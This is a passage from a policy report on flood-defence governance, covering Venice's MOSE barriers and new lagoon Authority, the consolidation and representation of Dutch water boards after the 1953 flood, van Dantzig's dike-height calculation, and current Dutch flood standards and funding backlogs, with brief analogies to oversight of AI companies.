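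In 2020 Parliament created a public body, the Authority for the Venice Lagoon, and in 2022 it added "New Magistrato alle Acque" to the body's name. The Authority is meant to take over all the old Magistrato's duties and to maintain MOSE through a company it owns outright. It can have up to 100 staff, including those who transfer from the Provveditorato. The law also appointed a liquidator to wind up the consortium once the Authority takes charge of the barriers. On paper this addresses the central weakness, because the people who maintain and study the works would no longer work for the builder.

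The Authority may be less independent of the government. The prime minister appoints its president for three years, renewable once, and the president appoints both the management committee and the seven expert advisers. The public works ministry supervises the Authority, although Italy's Court of Auditors checks its finances.

The Authority has taken a long time to set up. Roberto Rossetto, an architect, became its first president in March 2024, but by the end of January 2025 it had still not started work. In May 2026 its officials were meeting the consortium about the future of the workers, a few days after a new company was created. The next month the government released €330 million to complete and maintain MOSE, but sent it to the Provveditorato rather than the Authority. Trade unions called this a return to the old arrangement, and a city councillor, Nicola Pellicani, said the Authority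 had in effect lost control of its own affairs. The mayor welcomed the money. These reactions come from a Corriere del Veneto report in Zazoom's *Arrivano i soldi per Mose e lavoratori ma sindacati e Pd protestano* (2026).

### The barriers since 2020

MOSE works. Operators raised the barriers 156 times, or about 27 times a year, between 3 October 2020 and the end of July 2026, according to Zazoom's *Venezia al Mose servono ritocchi per 16 milioni* (2026). Baldin and colleagues, who criticise much of the law behind the project, agree that it is protecting the historic centre. So the barrier is useful even though its supervisor was captured. The harm from that capture is more likely to lie in the price, the delay and the attention that went to construction instead of the rest of the lagoon, though nobody can say exactly what an independent Magistrato would have achieved.

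A University of Padua study in *Nature Water* found that the barriers also reduce the sediment reaching the lagoon's salt marshes by 32%, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Il Mose salva Venezia ma distrugge la laguna* (2026). The marshes need sediment to keep up with the rising sea. Researchers at OGS, an Italian oceanography institute, also describe a trade-off between protecting the city and harming the lagoon, as Bertollini (2026) reports in *Il Mose protegge Venezia ma ha impatti sulla laguna, lo studio*. Girolamo Priuli, a Venetian noble of the savi's time, wrote that their main task was to keep the lagoon from turning into mainland, whereas today the lagoon is losing its marshes and mudflats.

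Rising seas will probably require more closures. In November 2026 Rossetto warned that if the sea keeps rising, water will reach the airport runway and a main street in the resort of Jesolo (Zazoom, *Laguna l' allarme del presidente Rossetto*, 2026).

The 2020 law set aside €40 million a year until 2034 to maintain MOSE. Later budgets had raised this to €63 million a year by November 2026, but the estimated need was €120 million. Zazoom's *Mose di Venezia mancano oltre 400 milioni € per gestione e manutenzione* (2026) put the total shortfall up to 2034 at more than €400 million. Of the 78 gates, 72 had yet to be reconditioned.

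## The Dutch water boards since the flood of 1953

Venice put its whole lagoon under one office, whereas the Netherlands had about 2,670 water boards in January 1953. A few were large regional bodies like Rijnland, but many drained a single polder, a piece of low land enclosed by dikes. About 140 only looked after roads or bridges. Most boards were small, according to *Between arguments, interests and expertise* (Mostert, 2016), a history of the boards since 1953. They often collected too little tax to hire engineers, and sometimes too little to maintain their works.

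The boards also shared the cost of the sea dikes badly. Coastal polders often had to maintain a dike alone, while in many cases the polders further inland paid nothing, although the same dike protected them. Frisian dike law had required inland farms to contribute seven centuries earlier. In Zeeland, a province of islands in the south-west, twenty boards managed the dikes of "calamitous polders", which were too poor to maintain the dikes themselves.

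Mergers would have spread the cost, but landowners had reasons to resist them. Lightly taxed land was worth more and had often cost more to buy. If the tax on one hectare was 10 guilders a year lower than on another, and buyers wanted a 4% return, the hectare with the lower tax would sell for about 250 guilders more. A merger that evened out the tax would take that 250 guilders from whoever owned the land at the time. Farmers also feared that bigger boards would rely on paid staff instead of farmers' labour, and some board members did not want to lose their status.

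### What failed in 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm drove the North Sea over and through the dikes of the south-west. It killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands and flooded about 136,000 hectares, though Canon van Nederland's *The great flood* puts the area at 200,000. The dikes broke in about 150 places. D'Angremond (2003) explains in *From Disaster to Delta Project* that most of the damage came from water running over the top and washing away the inner slope. Most breaches were on the southern shores of the islands, where the dikes were lower because builders had expected the worst waves from the north-west.

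Havekes and van Dam (2022), in *Dutch Regional Water Authorities*, blame the small size of the boards, which dated from a time when dikes were small. Since then the land had sunk, reclamation had narrowed the sea inlets so that storms pushed the water higher, and farmers no longer accepted flooded fields in winter. Dikes had to become much bigger, but the boards stayed the same size and could not borrow for major works, a pattern this report calls drift. Zeeland alone had more than 300 boards.

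Warnings also failed. The national storm surge service sent telegrams, but some local officials had no connection to the service and others were out celebrating. The national radio had stopped broadcasting on Saturday night out of respect for Sunday.

The government's emergency bill put the state in charge of repairs and, temporarily, of supervising the boards. The government argued that neither the boards nor the provinces had the engineers to coordinate the work. Some members of parliament objected that many state-run dikes had failed as well. Several members were current or former water board officials, so they were hardly neutral, but the objection was a good one, because the state's dikes had broken even though it had engineers and could borrow. The small size of the boards explains why coastal polders could not afford higher dikes, but not why a national agency had neglected its own.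 Mostert does not divide the breaches between state dikes and board dikes, which would be the best test of how much the boards' size mattered.

Central Holland nearly flooded as well. A dike on the Hollandse IJssel that protected more than a million people began to give way, and a skipper steered his ship into the gap. Johan van Veen, an engineer who was on that river the same day, later attributed the escape to "sheer undeserved luck".

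### Johan van Veen's warnings

Van Veen had warned for years that the dikes were too low. From 1933 he led the research service of Rijkswaterstaat, the state water agency, and in the late 1930s he reported that the dikes around Dordrecht and on other islands were in very poor condition. He proposed raising them, joining separate rings of dikes and damming some of the channels between them. Meyer (2022), reviewing Willem van der Ham's biography *Johan van Veen, meester van de zee*, writes that Van Veen's superiors found this too radical and put it aside.

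Other engineers reached similar conclusions. *Coastal modelling for flood defence* (Battjes and Gerritsen, 2002) describes the old rule, which was to build a dike three feet higher than the highest flood on record. A coast that had so far escaped severe storms could therefore end up with low dikes. In an article published in 1939, P.J. Wemelsfelder, also of Rijkswaterstaat, instead estimated how often extreme water levels would occur and concluded that many dikes in the south-west were too low. By the same kind of calculation, the water level of 1953 would be expected about once in 300 years.

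The government took the matter seriously enough to appoint a Storm Flood Committee in April 1939, with van Veen as its secretary. The committee projected flood levels to the year 2000, as van Veen had in his own first estimates, *Te verwachten stormvloedstanden op de benedenrivieren* (1939). For Hook of Holland, at the mouth of Rotterdam's shipping channel, it calculated a flood level of just over 4 metres above the Dutch reference level, although the highest flood in its records was 3.28 metres, in 1894. In 1953, fourteen years after the committee was appointed, the water there reached about 3.85 metres, close to the committee's estimate. These figures come from a speech by the responsible minister, printed in the final report of the Delta Committee, which he set up after the flood.

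The usual explanation for the delay is the war. The German occupation stopped maintenance on the coast, and after 1945 the country had to rebuild its houses and repair the dikes that bombing and deliberate flooding had wrecked. Van Veen's manner did not help. Design Museum's *Mapping Modernity* (2023) describes his reputation as the agency's "difficult" official, and Watersnoodmuseum's *High Tide* reports that people found him rather irritating. His superiors also dismissed his larger schemes as fantasies, including a 1943 plan to let several of the big sea inlets silt up and turn them into farmland.

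But his personality can't be the main reason, since Wemelsfelder and a government committee had found the same weakness. Money and responsibility probably mattered more. In February 1953 the minister described the choice as one between raising more than 1,000 kilometres of dike by a metre or more and closing off the sea inlets. The boards that would have had to raise the dikes could not pay for it, and the reports recommending improvements did not win political support. Many of the warnings were in internal government documents, so voters in Zeeland had little reason to demand action.

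The government took some steps to address the problem. From 1940, new and heightened dikes on the mainland of North Brabant followed the committee's figures, and in 1950 engineers protected the islands beside the Brielse Maas by damming it. In September 1952, the government announced plans for higher dikes and studies of larger dams. Van Veen submitted his proposal for closing the inlets on 29 January 1953, two days before the storm.

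After the flood, van Veen became secretary of the Delta Committee, and later writers call him the father of its plan. His employer, Rijkswaterstaat, did not become much more comfortable with criticism. For a new edition of his book *The Art of a Nation*, van Veen (1962) wrote the chapter on the flood as "Dr. Cassandra", after the Trojan princess whose warnings nobody believed. According to an editor's note, the pseudonym let him criticise flood policy without a conflict with his employer. When he later argued that digging Rotterdam's port further inland would let in higher water and more salt, the city's mayor was furious, and the head of Rijkswaterstaat ordered van Veen not to speak out like that again.

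### From 2,670 boards to 21

In its final report, the Delta Committee said that many of the bodies in charge of dikes lacked the size and capacity for their task. It wanted each board to cover the whole area that its dikes protected and to be large enough to employ trained scientists and act at once in an emergency.

The number of boards fell to about 2,000 by 1962, 800 by 1974, 153 by 1988 and 63 by 1999. There have been 21 since 2017, not counting a board of 100 hectares in the north. Zeeland now has one board. Some small boards fought the mergers, but the 1953 flood was fresh in people's minds, and the best-known spokesmen for the boards worked for large boards or for the provinces. They wanted a stronger system and had little reason to defend its weakest parts.

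Mergers alone did not solve the money problem. In 1960 the water tax often took between 30% and 50% of the rental value of land, and in a few cases more than 100%. This was as heavy as in the worst periods in the Oude Yevene, the exposed Flemish board where owners gave up their land. The government also kept farm rents low, which left landowners with less income to pay the tax. In 1963 the boards' national association asked the state to cover 30% of their budgets. A commission of civil servants refused in 1967 and proposed taking roads and the coastal dikes away from the boards. The boards kept their dikes, and the state agreed to pay for strengthening them under national safety standards set after the flood.

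The boards needed new taxpayers to fund their ordinary budgets, which meant sharing control. South Holland already made owners of buildings pay at the time of the flood, but it kept their rates low in towns because owners who covered more than half of the costs would have had a claim to a majority on the board. The farmers accepted a smaller budget to stay in charge. The large owners at Gaternisse went further and held up dike repairs to control the spending. From 1992, a national act added residents as a group that paid taxes and had its own seats.

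Polluters had gained seats earlier, when two boards took on sewage treatment in 1950. The boards had been reluctant, partly because of the cost and partly because polluters who paid would need seats. On those two boards, town councils appointed members to represent households, and chambers of commerce appointed members to represent industry. After a 1969 act on water pollution, most provinces gave sewage treatment to existing boards or set up new ones for it. Treatment plants were expensive, which gave small boards another reason to merge.

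By 2014 the charge for sewage treatment brought in €1.24 billion, or 48% of the boards' tax income. This large second task mostly did not become mission creep, because it had its own charge and did not have to draw on the money for dikes. There is still a fair argument that it belongs elsewhere. In 1977 the minister thought it had more to do with waste than with water levels, and the OECD's *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014) found the water board model less suitable for sewage than for floods.

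### Who pays and who decides

The Dutch call the principle behind these arrangements "pay, say and interest". People with an interest in a board's work should pay for it, and should have seats in proportion to that interest. The boards apply this principle partly through reserved seats, which are kept for a named interest such as farming and are not filled by general election.

The principle has two strengths. The tax can only fund the board's own tasks, so those who pay it can see how the board spends their money and can object. A farmer whose potatoes rot when the ditch water is too high will also notice poor management sooner than most voters.

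Interest is much harder to measure than money. In 1977 the minister nevertheless decided that seats should follow interest rather than payment, and that farming deserved good representation because farmers' livelihoods depend on water. This is reasonable, but it also lets a group claim more seats than it pays for if it persuades others that its interest is special.

The table shows each group's share of the tax and its share of the seats. Mostert gives the tax shares for 2014 and the seats after the 2015 election. The last column shows the seats after the law changed in December 2022.

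| Group | Share of tax, 2014 | Share of seats, 2015 | Share of seats, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 75.7% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Owners of farmland | 6.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Owners of nature areas | 0.1% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Businesses | 18.1% | 10.7% | None |

In 2015, farming had twice the share of seats that its taxes would justify. Farmers also won seats meant for other groups, which increased their influence further. In total, they held between 17% and 38% of the seats, depending on the board. Businesses paid three times as much tax as farming but had fewer seats.

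### Elections that few people noticed

From 1992, residents voted for individual candidates rather than parties. Most voters did not know what a water board did, let alone who the candidates were. Turnout was usually 20% to 25%, and the candidate at the top of the ballot paper nearly always won. Groups that organised their supporters well, including farmers, did better than expected for their size.

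Parliament introduced party lists for the 2008 election, but turnout was 22.7%, no higher than before. In 2015 the government held the water board elections on the same day as the provincial elections. Turnout rose to 43.7%, then to about 50% in 2019 and 53.6% in 2023 (the published vote totals imply about 56%). The shared election day therefore caused most of the increase, since party lists alone had not raised turnout.

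Many voters come for the provincial election and get a second ballot paper for the water board, so higher turnout doesn't necessarily mean that more people care about dikes. They are likely to choose the same party on both, so a board may change hands over an issue that has little to do with water. Yet the old elections were arguably worse, because a small, well-organised group could win them.

Low turnout in board elections may mean that voters are satisfied, as some defenders of the boards argued, but people who have never heard of the board also stay at home. In 2008 turnout passed 30% only in Zeeland, the province that the 1953 flood hit hardest, which suggests that people vote when they know what the board protects them from.

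### The dispute over reserved seats

Supporters of reserved seats argue that a water board differs from a parliament because it has a limited task that affects some groups far more than others. A general election could leave the most affected groups with nobody on the board. Towns have many more voters than the countryside, but their residents lose little if the water in a ditch is 20 centimetres too high. The organisations that filled the seats could also choose people who knew the subject.

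Opponents reply that everyone behind a dike has an interest in it. In 1979 two Social Democrats on an advisory commission wrote that the boards' work had become so mixed up with general government that any division of seats between interests would be arbitrary. Their party later asked why shipping and fishing had no seats. Wagemakers, a Christian Democratic senator, made one of the sharpest attacks, although his party usually defended the boards. He accepted that interest groups might have seats but thought it very undemocratic for organisations picked by the government to appoint the members. Mostert thinks the boards could be independent and have their own tax without reserving 28% of their seats.

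The opponents have the stronger argument about dikes, because a flood can drown tenants and shop assistants as well as farmers. The supporters are more convincing about everyday water levels, where a few hundred farms may bear nearly all the consequences of a decision.

The law of December 2022 gave the opponents most of what they wanted. It abolished the seats for businesses and left each board with two for farming and two for nature, a total of 84 of the 602 seats nationwide. Farming's guaranteed share of seats is now close to its share of the tax in 2014. By the same measure, the law left businesses worse off, since they pay a good deal of the tax but have no guaranteed seats, while owners of nature areas pay almost nothing and have as many seats as farmers.

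Three months later the Farmer–Citizen Movement, a new party that had grown out of farmers' protests, won 118 of the 518 elected seats with 19.9% of the vote. It came first in 14 of the 21 boards and in the provincial elections on the same day. Not all of its voters were farmers, and some of its support probably came from the Christian Democrats, who lost 24 seats. Even so, farming was clearly still represented after the law cut the number of its reserved seats. Opponents of such seats can fairly say that farmers do not need them. Supporters can answer that a protest party may collapse at the next election, and that two guaranteed seats would then matter more.

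### How the boards survived

Politicians have often proposed abolishing the boards or giving their work to other bodies. In the 1970s the province of Groningen wanted to take over almost all water management. In 2009 the provinces proposed turning the boards into provincial agencies, which they said would save €300 million to €400 million a year. The boards' association put the saving in administrative costs at €23 million. It then paid for a university study, which estimated the saving at €80 million and stressed the cost of reorganising. Before the 2010 election most parties wanted to abolish the boards or at least reconsider them.

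The association had already offered to have the boards take over part of the cost of strengthening the main flood defences, as the cabinet wanted to cut €100 million from the water budget. The boards also asked for control of the sewers but did not get it. The new coalition accepted the savings and kept the boards.

In 2012 another coalition planned to cut the boards to ten or twelve and eventually merge them into five large regions that would replace the provinces. Havekes, Koster and colleagues (2017), in *Water Governance*, the boards' own account of their system, call the plan a huge surprise because neither governing party had put it in its election programme. The government also wanted to remove the boards from the constitution. The five regions never came about, and the boards are still in the constitution.

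Mostert explains this survival by who stood to gain from change. Change happened when groups with a stake in the boards thought it would make them stronger, or when those groups were too weak to stop it. Small boards lost out in the 1950s and 1960s because they were weak and a disaster had discredited them. The boards that remained were large and professional, and no recent flood had discredited them.

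Party lists also helped the boards, although the Christian Democrats had opposed the lists as a threat to the boards' non-political character. Once parties had members on the boards, those members defended the boards. In 2012 the Social Democrats' draft programme proposed putting the boards under the provinces, but the party congress voted the proposal down. By then the party was the third largest on the boards and held five of the 25 board chairs.

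### Insiders on the advisory bodies

Parliament and ministers kept asking for advice on whether the country still needed water boards, and people close to the boards often helped to write it. In 1976 the association set up a commission on who should sit on the boards. It also set up a think tank on the boards' future, which reported in 1996, and a commission on their taxes in 1997. The tax commission's interim report stated that water management benefits everyone more or less equally, so everyone should pay. This idea might have undermined the special position of farmers and other groups. The final report dropped it and went back to the categories of the 1970s. The government based much of its 2007 reform on proposals from the boards.

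The OECD review of 2014 is the most interesting case, because the minister and the association commissioned it together to get an independent opinion from abroad. The Dutch team that worked with the OECD had four people from the ministry and three from the association. One of the three was Herman Havekes, who co-wrote *Water Governance* and *Dutch Regional Water Authorities* and whose 2008 thesis had concluded that independent boards had a future. The review called Dutch water management a "global reference", and the minister decided that nothing in it required a reorganisation.

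Expertise partly explains this. Most people who understand water law, dike finance and pumping stations have worked at or alongside a water board. The OECD also interviewed more than 150 people and used reviewers from four other countries. Its report did criticise the boards, including for how the Dutch system gives some interests too many seats.

It was also partly capture, though of a mild kind. Insiders could steer the advice without being dishonest, because they had spent their careers in the boards and naturally looked for ways to improve them rather than replace them. Mostert finds that the reports mostly supported independent boards and suggested modest changes. Groups without such ties were more willing to consider alternatives. The civil servants of 1967 wanted to take the coastal dikes away from the boards, and a working group set up by the finance ministry in 2002 included a state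 takeover among its four options. But those groups had interests too, because a finance ministry would rather not subsidise water boards, just as the provinces wanted the boards' work for themselves.

The people behind the dikes do not seem to have suffered much. Mostert judges that the boards are generally effective, and the country has not had a flood on the scale of 1953 since. National dams and national money are a large part of the reason, so the lack of such a flood is only weak evidence for the boards. The insiders were most successful at protecting the boards' independence and, until 2022, the reserved seats. That is far less serious than what happened in Venice, where officials used their office to serve the builder.

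If outsiders had held the majority on each advisory body and insiders had served as witnesses, the bodies might have kept the insiders' knowledge with less of their bias. AI oversight bodies will have the same difficulty, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

### The bill for households

The boards now fund themselves almost entirely. Their income had reached about €3.2 billion a year by 2022, up from about €2.8 billion in 2014. Residents provide roughly three-quarters of the tax. In 2016 a household that owned its home paid its board an average of €321, out of €805 in total water charges, including drinking water and sewers.

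The members elected in 2023 serve until the elections due in March 2027, so they set the taxes for 2025 and 2026. Residents now elect 86% of the members, and a board that wants to spend more on its pumps and dikes has to defend the increase to the voters who pay most of it. For most of the boards' history, the danger was that a few large landowners would hold the tax down. Millions of households could do the same, particularly if most of them get a tax bill every year but have never experienced a flood.

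## Dutch flood standards and the fund that pays for them

Poor upkeep does not seem to have caused most of the breaches in 1953. Wemelsfelder reported in *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood* that the seaward faces of the dikes were intact, although the water had risen 50 to 70 cm above the level they were meant to withstand. His employer, Rijkswaterstaat, was responsible for some of the dikes, so he had a reason to blame the storm. Still, the damage he described is what one would expect if the dikes were sound but too low.

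Engineers had not designed those dikes for any particular level of safety. In October 1953 the director of Delft's hydraulic laboratory asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig had a provisional answer by December. Dutch flood standards developed from his calculation for the Delta Committee. The standards are now legally binding and supported by regular assessments and a national fund, but the country is still far from meeting them.

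### Van Dantzig's calculation

A higher dike makes a flood less likely but never impossible. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, Van Dantzig (1956) therefore looked for the height that minimizes the total of the dike's cost and the expected cost of future floods.

Raising the dike by X metres costs kX. There is also a fixed cost for starting work, but it is the same at every height and does not affect the answer. The extra height reduces the yearly chance of a flood from p to p·exp(−aX). If a flood destroys property worth V, the expected loss is p·V·exp(−aX) a year. A reserve earning interest at rate r could cover that loss forever if it held the yearly loss divided by r. The total cost C is therefore:

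C(X) = kX + (pV/r)·exp(−aX)

The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

k = (apV/r)·exp(−aX), so X = (1/a)·ln(apV/(rk))

The table gives van Dantzig's own figures, which he took from the cautious end of each range.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Metres to add to the dike | To be calculated |
| k | Cost of raising the dikes around the area by one metre | 42 million guilders |
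| p | Yearly chance that water rises above the present height of 4.25 m | 0.0038, or 1 in 263 |
| a | How quickly that chance falls with height | 2.6 per metre, so it halves every 27 cm |
| V | Loss if the dike breaks | 10 billion guilders |
| r | Discount rate: interest minus economic growth | 2% a year |

With these figures apV/(rk) is about 118. Its natural logarithm is 4.77, and dividing by 2.6 gives an increase of 1.83 metres, for a total height of 6.08 metres. The first extra centimetre costs 420,000 guilders and cuts expected future losses by about 49 million. Each further centimetre saves a little less. At 1.83 metres the saving has fallen to 420,000 guilders, and raising the dike any further would cost more than it saved.

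If V doubles to 20 billion guilders, the best height rises by ln 2/a, or 27 cm, to 6.35 metres. The yearly chance of a flood at the best height halves, from about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 62,000. Doubling p, or halving r or k, would add the same 27 cm.

This short formula leaves out sinking land and human lives. Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 metres a century. His longer version includes upkeep by assuming that somebody restores the lost height at regular intervals, forever. He also doubled V to cover lives and other things without a price. For the flood of 1953, this would have added roughly a million guilders for each person killed. Using the worst value for every input, he got 6.73 metres, but he thought that combination too pessimistic and judged about 6 metres to be enough.

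### Doubtful inputs

Van Dantzig was open about the uncertainty in his calculations. His reliable tide records went back only to 1888, and he was using them to estimate floods that might come once in many thousands of years. The highest recorded floods tended to be higher than his curve predicted. Nobody could give him a sound interest rate for the next few centuries. He wanted the responsible authorities, not scientists, to decide how much extra to allow for human lives, but he admitted that part of their decision "already hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

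Such errors change the height only slightly because of the logarithm, but they change the flood chance much more. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter, gives the figures the Delta Committee used for South Holland. Compared with van Dantzig, the committee assumed more damage (24.2 billion guilders), a lower discount rate (1.5%) and a lower chance of very high water.

| Calculation or decision | Water level the dike must withstand | Yearly chance of higher water |
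| --- | --- | --- |
| Short formula with van Dantzig's figures | 6.08 m | 1 in 31,000 |
| The same, with V doubled | 6.35 m | 1 in 62,000 |
| Delta Committee's figures for South Holland | 5.83 m | 1 in 125,000 |
| Standard that politicians chose for South Holland | About 5.0 m, on the committee's curve | 1 in 10,000 |

The short formula and the committee's calculation give dike heights only 25 cm apart. But on the committee's curve, water would rise above van Dantzig's 6.08 metres about once in 260,000 years, rather than once in 31,000. A dike's stated safety therefore depends heavily on which curve an expert picks. Anyone setting a similar number for AI accidents would have even less data.

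A larger error was that Van Dantzig counted only floods from water rising above the dike. A dike can also fail because the soil in or under it gives way. When engineers later analysed the whole system, they found that dikes in most areas were less safe than the official numbers implied, although they had expected them to be safer. River dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often had about a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any year.

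A fixed flood chance also becomes too lenient as the country gets richer, even if every dike still meets it, which is a clear case of drift. At the best height, the expected loss is rk/a, or about 320,000 guilders a year with van Dantzig's figures, whatever the value of V. If the wealth behind a dike doubles, the flood chance therefore has to halve to keep the expected loss the same. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam and Morks, 2006) called the method behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) argued for controlling the expected yearly loss.

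### The standards since 2017

In 2017 the Netherlands replaced flood standards that specified a water level with limits on the chance of a flood. The main flood defences, including dikes, dunes and storm barriers, are divided into 237 stretches, each with its own limit. The minister explained the system to parliament in a January letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026). Nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, after allowing for evacuation. The limit is stricter where a flood could kill many people, do great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

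These rules are less likely to become outdated. They already allow for the growth in population and wealth expected by 2050, and the government must review them every twelve years. They also account for the rising sea, because they limit the chance of flooding instead of setting a fixed dike height. A dike that meets the limit today may no longer comply in thirty years, when the same storm brings higher water. All stretches must comply by 1 January 2050.

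The water boards and Rijkswaterstaat assess their own defences, and a national inspectorate checks the results. Each stretch has a stricter warning value, so that its manager can start preparing repairs before the dike falls below the legal limit. The first full round under the new standards ran from 2017 to 2023. According to the inspectorate's *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023), 62% of the stretches did not meet the standard. This is less serious than it sounds, because usually only part of a stretch needs work and the deadline is still far off.

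Regular assessment is older than the present standards. Knoeff's timeline in *zicht op versterkingsopgave tot 2050* shows earlier rounds starting in 2000 and 2006, each alongside a new programme of dike works. Between assessments, the boards have a legal duty to maintain their dikes and report on them. Wetterskip Fryslân's yearly report, *Rapportage waterveiligheid zorgplicht primaire keringen 2025*, records that in 2023 the board found it needed to make its data easier to trace, and that it joined a national effort to improve this.

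### The Delta Fund and the Delta Commissioner

The boards pay for routine upkeep from their own taxes, but strengthening a long sea dike can cost far more than one board can raise. The state and the boards therefore run a joint strengthening programme and split the bill by a fixed formula. The Delta Commissioner's letter presenting the 2026 Deltaprogramma, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, describes this as solidarity, since everyone in the country contributes. Sharing the bill prevents the situation in Zeeland before 1953, when coastal polders often had to maintain a dike alone. It may also weaken the incentive to economise, because a board that overspends is partly using other people's money. A board has to finish each phase of the work before the programme subsidises the next.

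The national money comes from the Delta Fund, which the Water Act separates from the rest of the budget. The fund plans its spending about ten years ahead, which suits projects that outlast a government. But its annual report, the *Jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, shows that most of its income is a contribution from the infrastructure ministry's budget. Parliament has to approve that contribution, so the fund is much less independent than a water board with its own tax.

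The Delta Commissioner leads the national programme. The official website, Deltaprogramma (2026), describes the post as an independent government commissioner. Every year the commissioner proposes what the country should do, and the cabinet sends the proposal to parliament with its reply. Johan van Veen's warnings before 1953 were often in internal documents, which a government could ignore without explaining why. It is harder for a government to do that with the commissioner's proposals, because parliament sees them.

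The commissioner can only advise, however. In 2025 Co Verdaas, who holds the post, asked for an investigation into long-term funding. In its reply, the cabinet agreed that the costs would grow and promised the investigation, but no extra money. In September 2026 Verdaas said that spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing had to rise from just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He leads the programme that would get much of this money, so he has an interest in a larger budget. But he also warned, in Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), that technology alone would not be enough and that people would have to use the land differently.

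### What a parliament could undo

| Part of the system | How it protects upkeep | How politicians could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boards' duty to maintain dikes, with their own taxes | Routine work does not have to compete for national money | Parliament could change the law, but removing the boards altogether would also mean amending the constitution |
| Flood-chance standards | Every dike has a legal target | The government can relax a standard by decree |
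| Regular assessments | The public can see the backlog before a flood reveals it | Parliament could make them less frequent |
| Delta Commissioner | The cabinet has to deal with a public proposal every year | The cabinet can reject the advice, and parliament could abolish the post |
| Delta Fund | Money for water is separate and planned years ahead | Parliament can vote for a smaller contribution in any budget |

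The boards' duty and taxes are the hardest to undo, and the fund is the easiest to cut. A general government cut in administrative costs has already affected the Delta Fund, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A government can also put off decisions. In January 2026 the minister called for quick decisions on the pumping station at IJmuiden and the sluices in the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea, but left them to the next cabinet. The IJmuiden works alone could cost about €2 billion.

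The standards make it obvious when funding falls short, though they do not force parliament to provide enough money. A Dutch member of parliament can ask how many kilometres of dike are still below the standard, whereas landowners in medieval Flanders could vote for a lower dike tax without anyone knowing how far the dike had fallen below a safe level.

### The backlog

By January 2026, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that need strengthening met the standard. Over ten years, the programme had completed about 23 kilometres a year. It now has 24 years to complete the other 1,170 kilometres, which requires about 49 a year, or about twice its pace so far. The organisers always expected a slow start, because a project can spend years in preparation.

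The total length is an estimate. HWBP's *Opgave- en ontwikkelbehoeftegesprekken* (2025) describes how the programme consulted dike managers and outside specialists because it was so unsure how many kilometres would need work by 2050. If the total were higher than estimated, the deadline would be harder to meet even if every project went to plan.

The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat acknowledged that project costs were rising faster than inflation, that projects were missing milestones and that the incentives to save money did not always work. The state and the water boards have agreed to plan the work more centrally, settle more details before a project begins and divide the financial risks differently. These changes are too recent to judge. Permits have also caused delays. Parliament's infrastructure committee (the vaste commissie voor Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) asked in its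 *Lijst van vragen* whether the 2050 goal was still realistic.

The programme also had budget problems when it sped up. Delays had often left the Delta Fund with unspent money, so the ministry scheduled more work than the fund could pay for if nothing was delayed. In 2025 the dike programme performed better than expected, and the fund overspent. Members of parliament put its spending at €183.7 million above the forecast. Under the budget rules, a deficit comes out of the next year's money, so the ministry moved €225 million from 2027 to 2026. This left €2.1 billion for each year, according to the ministers' answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2026). The fund ran short when work sped up a little, so it will probably need much more money for the pace to double.

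Dike projects also compete with other work for money from the Delta Fund. A programme to improve water quality was €420–500 million short, and the ministry set aside €82 million of the fund's unallocated money to help cover the gap. Cleaner water is a legitimate aim, but that money is no longer available for dikes, so there is at least some risk of mission creep.

Maintaining an old structure can also be the wrong choice. The ministry cancelled a renovation of the old sluices in the Afsluitdijk, partly because even after repair they could not have discharged enough water as the sea rose. The €152.8 million budget went back into the fund, although the country will still need new discharge capacity there.

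The latest edition of the plan, Deltaprogramma (2026), keeps the national goal of basic protection for everyone behind the dikes by 2050. In 2020, 78% of these people had it, but the programme's forecast for 2027 was only 79%.

### Lowering the standard

A government can also shrink a backlog by relaxing the standard. In January 2026 the minister proposed this for eleven stretches, most of them on the Wadden Islands off the north coast. On one stretch on Terschelling, the permitted flood chance would rise from 1 in 3,000 a year to 1 in 100. On Schiermonnikoog it would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would remove most of the planned dike work. The government makes such changes by decree after taking advice from the Council of State, as it did for an earlier set of changes (Raad van State, 2025).

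The minister had good reasons to relax some standards. The original standards had used cautious assumptions about evacuation, and newer flood simulations showed that fewer people would die in some areas. Money spent making a dike higher than necessary also can't be used to strengthen a dangerous one. The review left most standards unchanged, and the minister expected it to affect planned work immediately only on Schiermonnikoog. Several of the other stretches with relaxed standards had just been strengthened, so the change would save little there for now.

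However, the ministry that sets the standards also helps to pay for meeting them. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government said that the basic protection was not changing, but also mentioned the large shortage of money for flood protection. Officials in the north wanted a different standard for the islands, and the minister refused because the same method should apply everywhere. The boards accepted the method but worried that it would be hard to explain to residents, and they complained that the ministry had involved them too late.

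The new numbers depend heavily on evacuation. A person's yearly chance of dying is the chance of a flood that year multiplied by the chance of dying in it. The basic protection allows a flood to kill up to one person in 100 where the yearly flood chance is 1 in 1,000, but only one in 1,000 where it is 1 in 100. The relaxed standard on Schiermonnikoog is therefore safe enough only if at least 999 out of 1,000 people would survive a flood. Studies for each island found enough places to shelter, but people would have to reach them in time, and in 1953 the warnings did not reach everyone.

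## The New Orleans levee boards before and after Katrina

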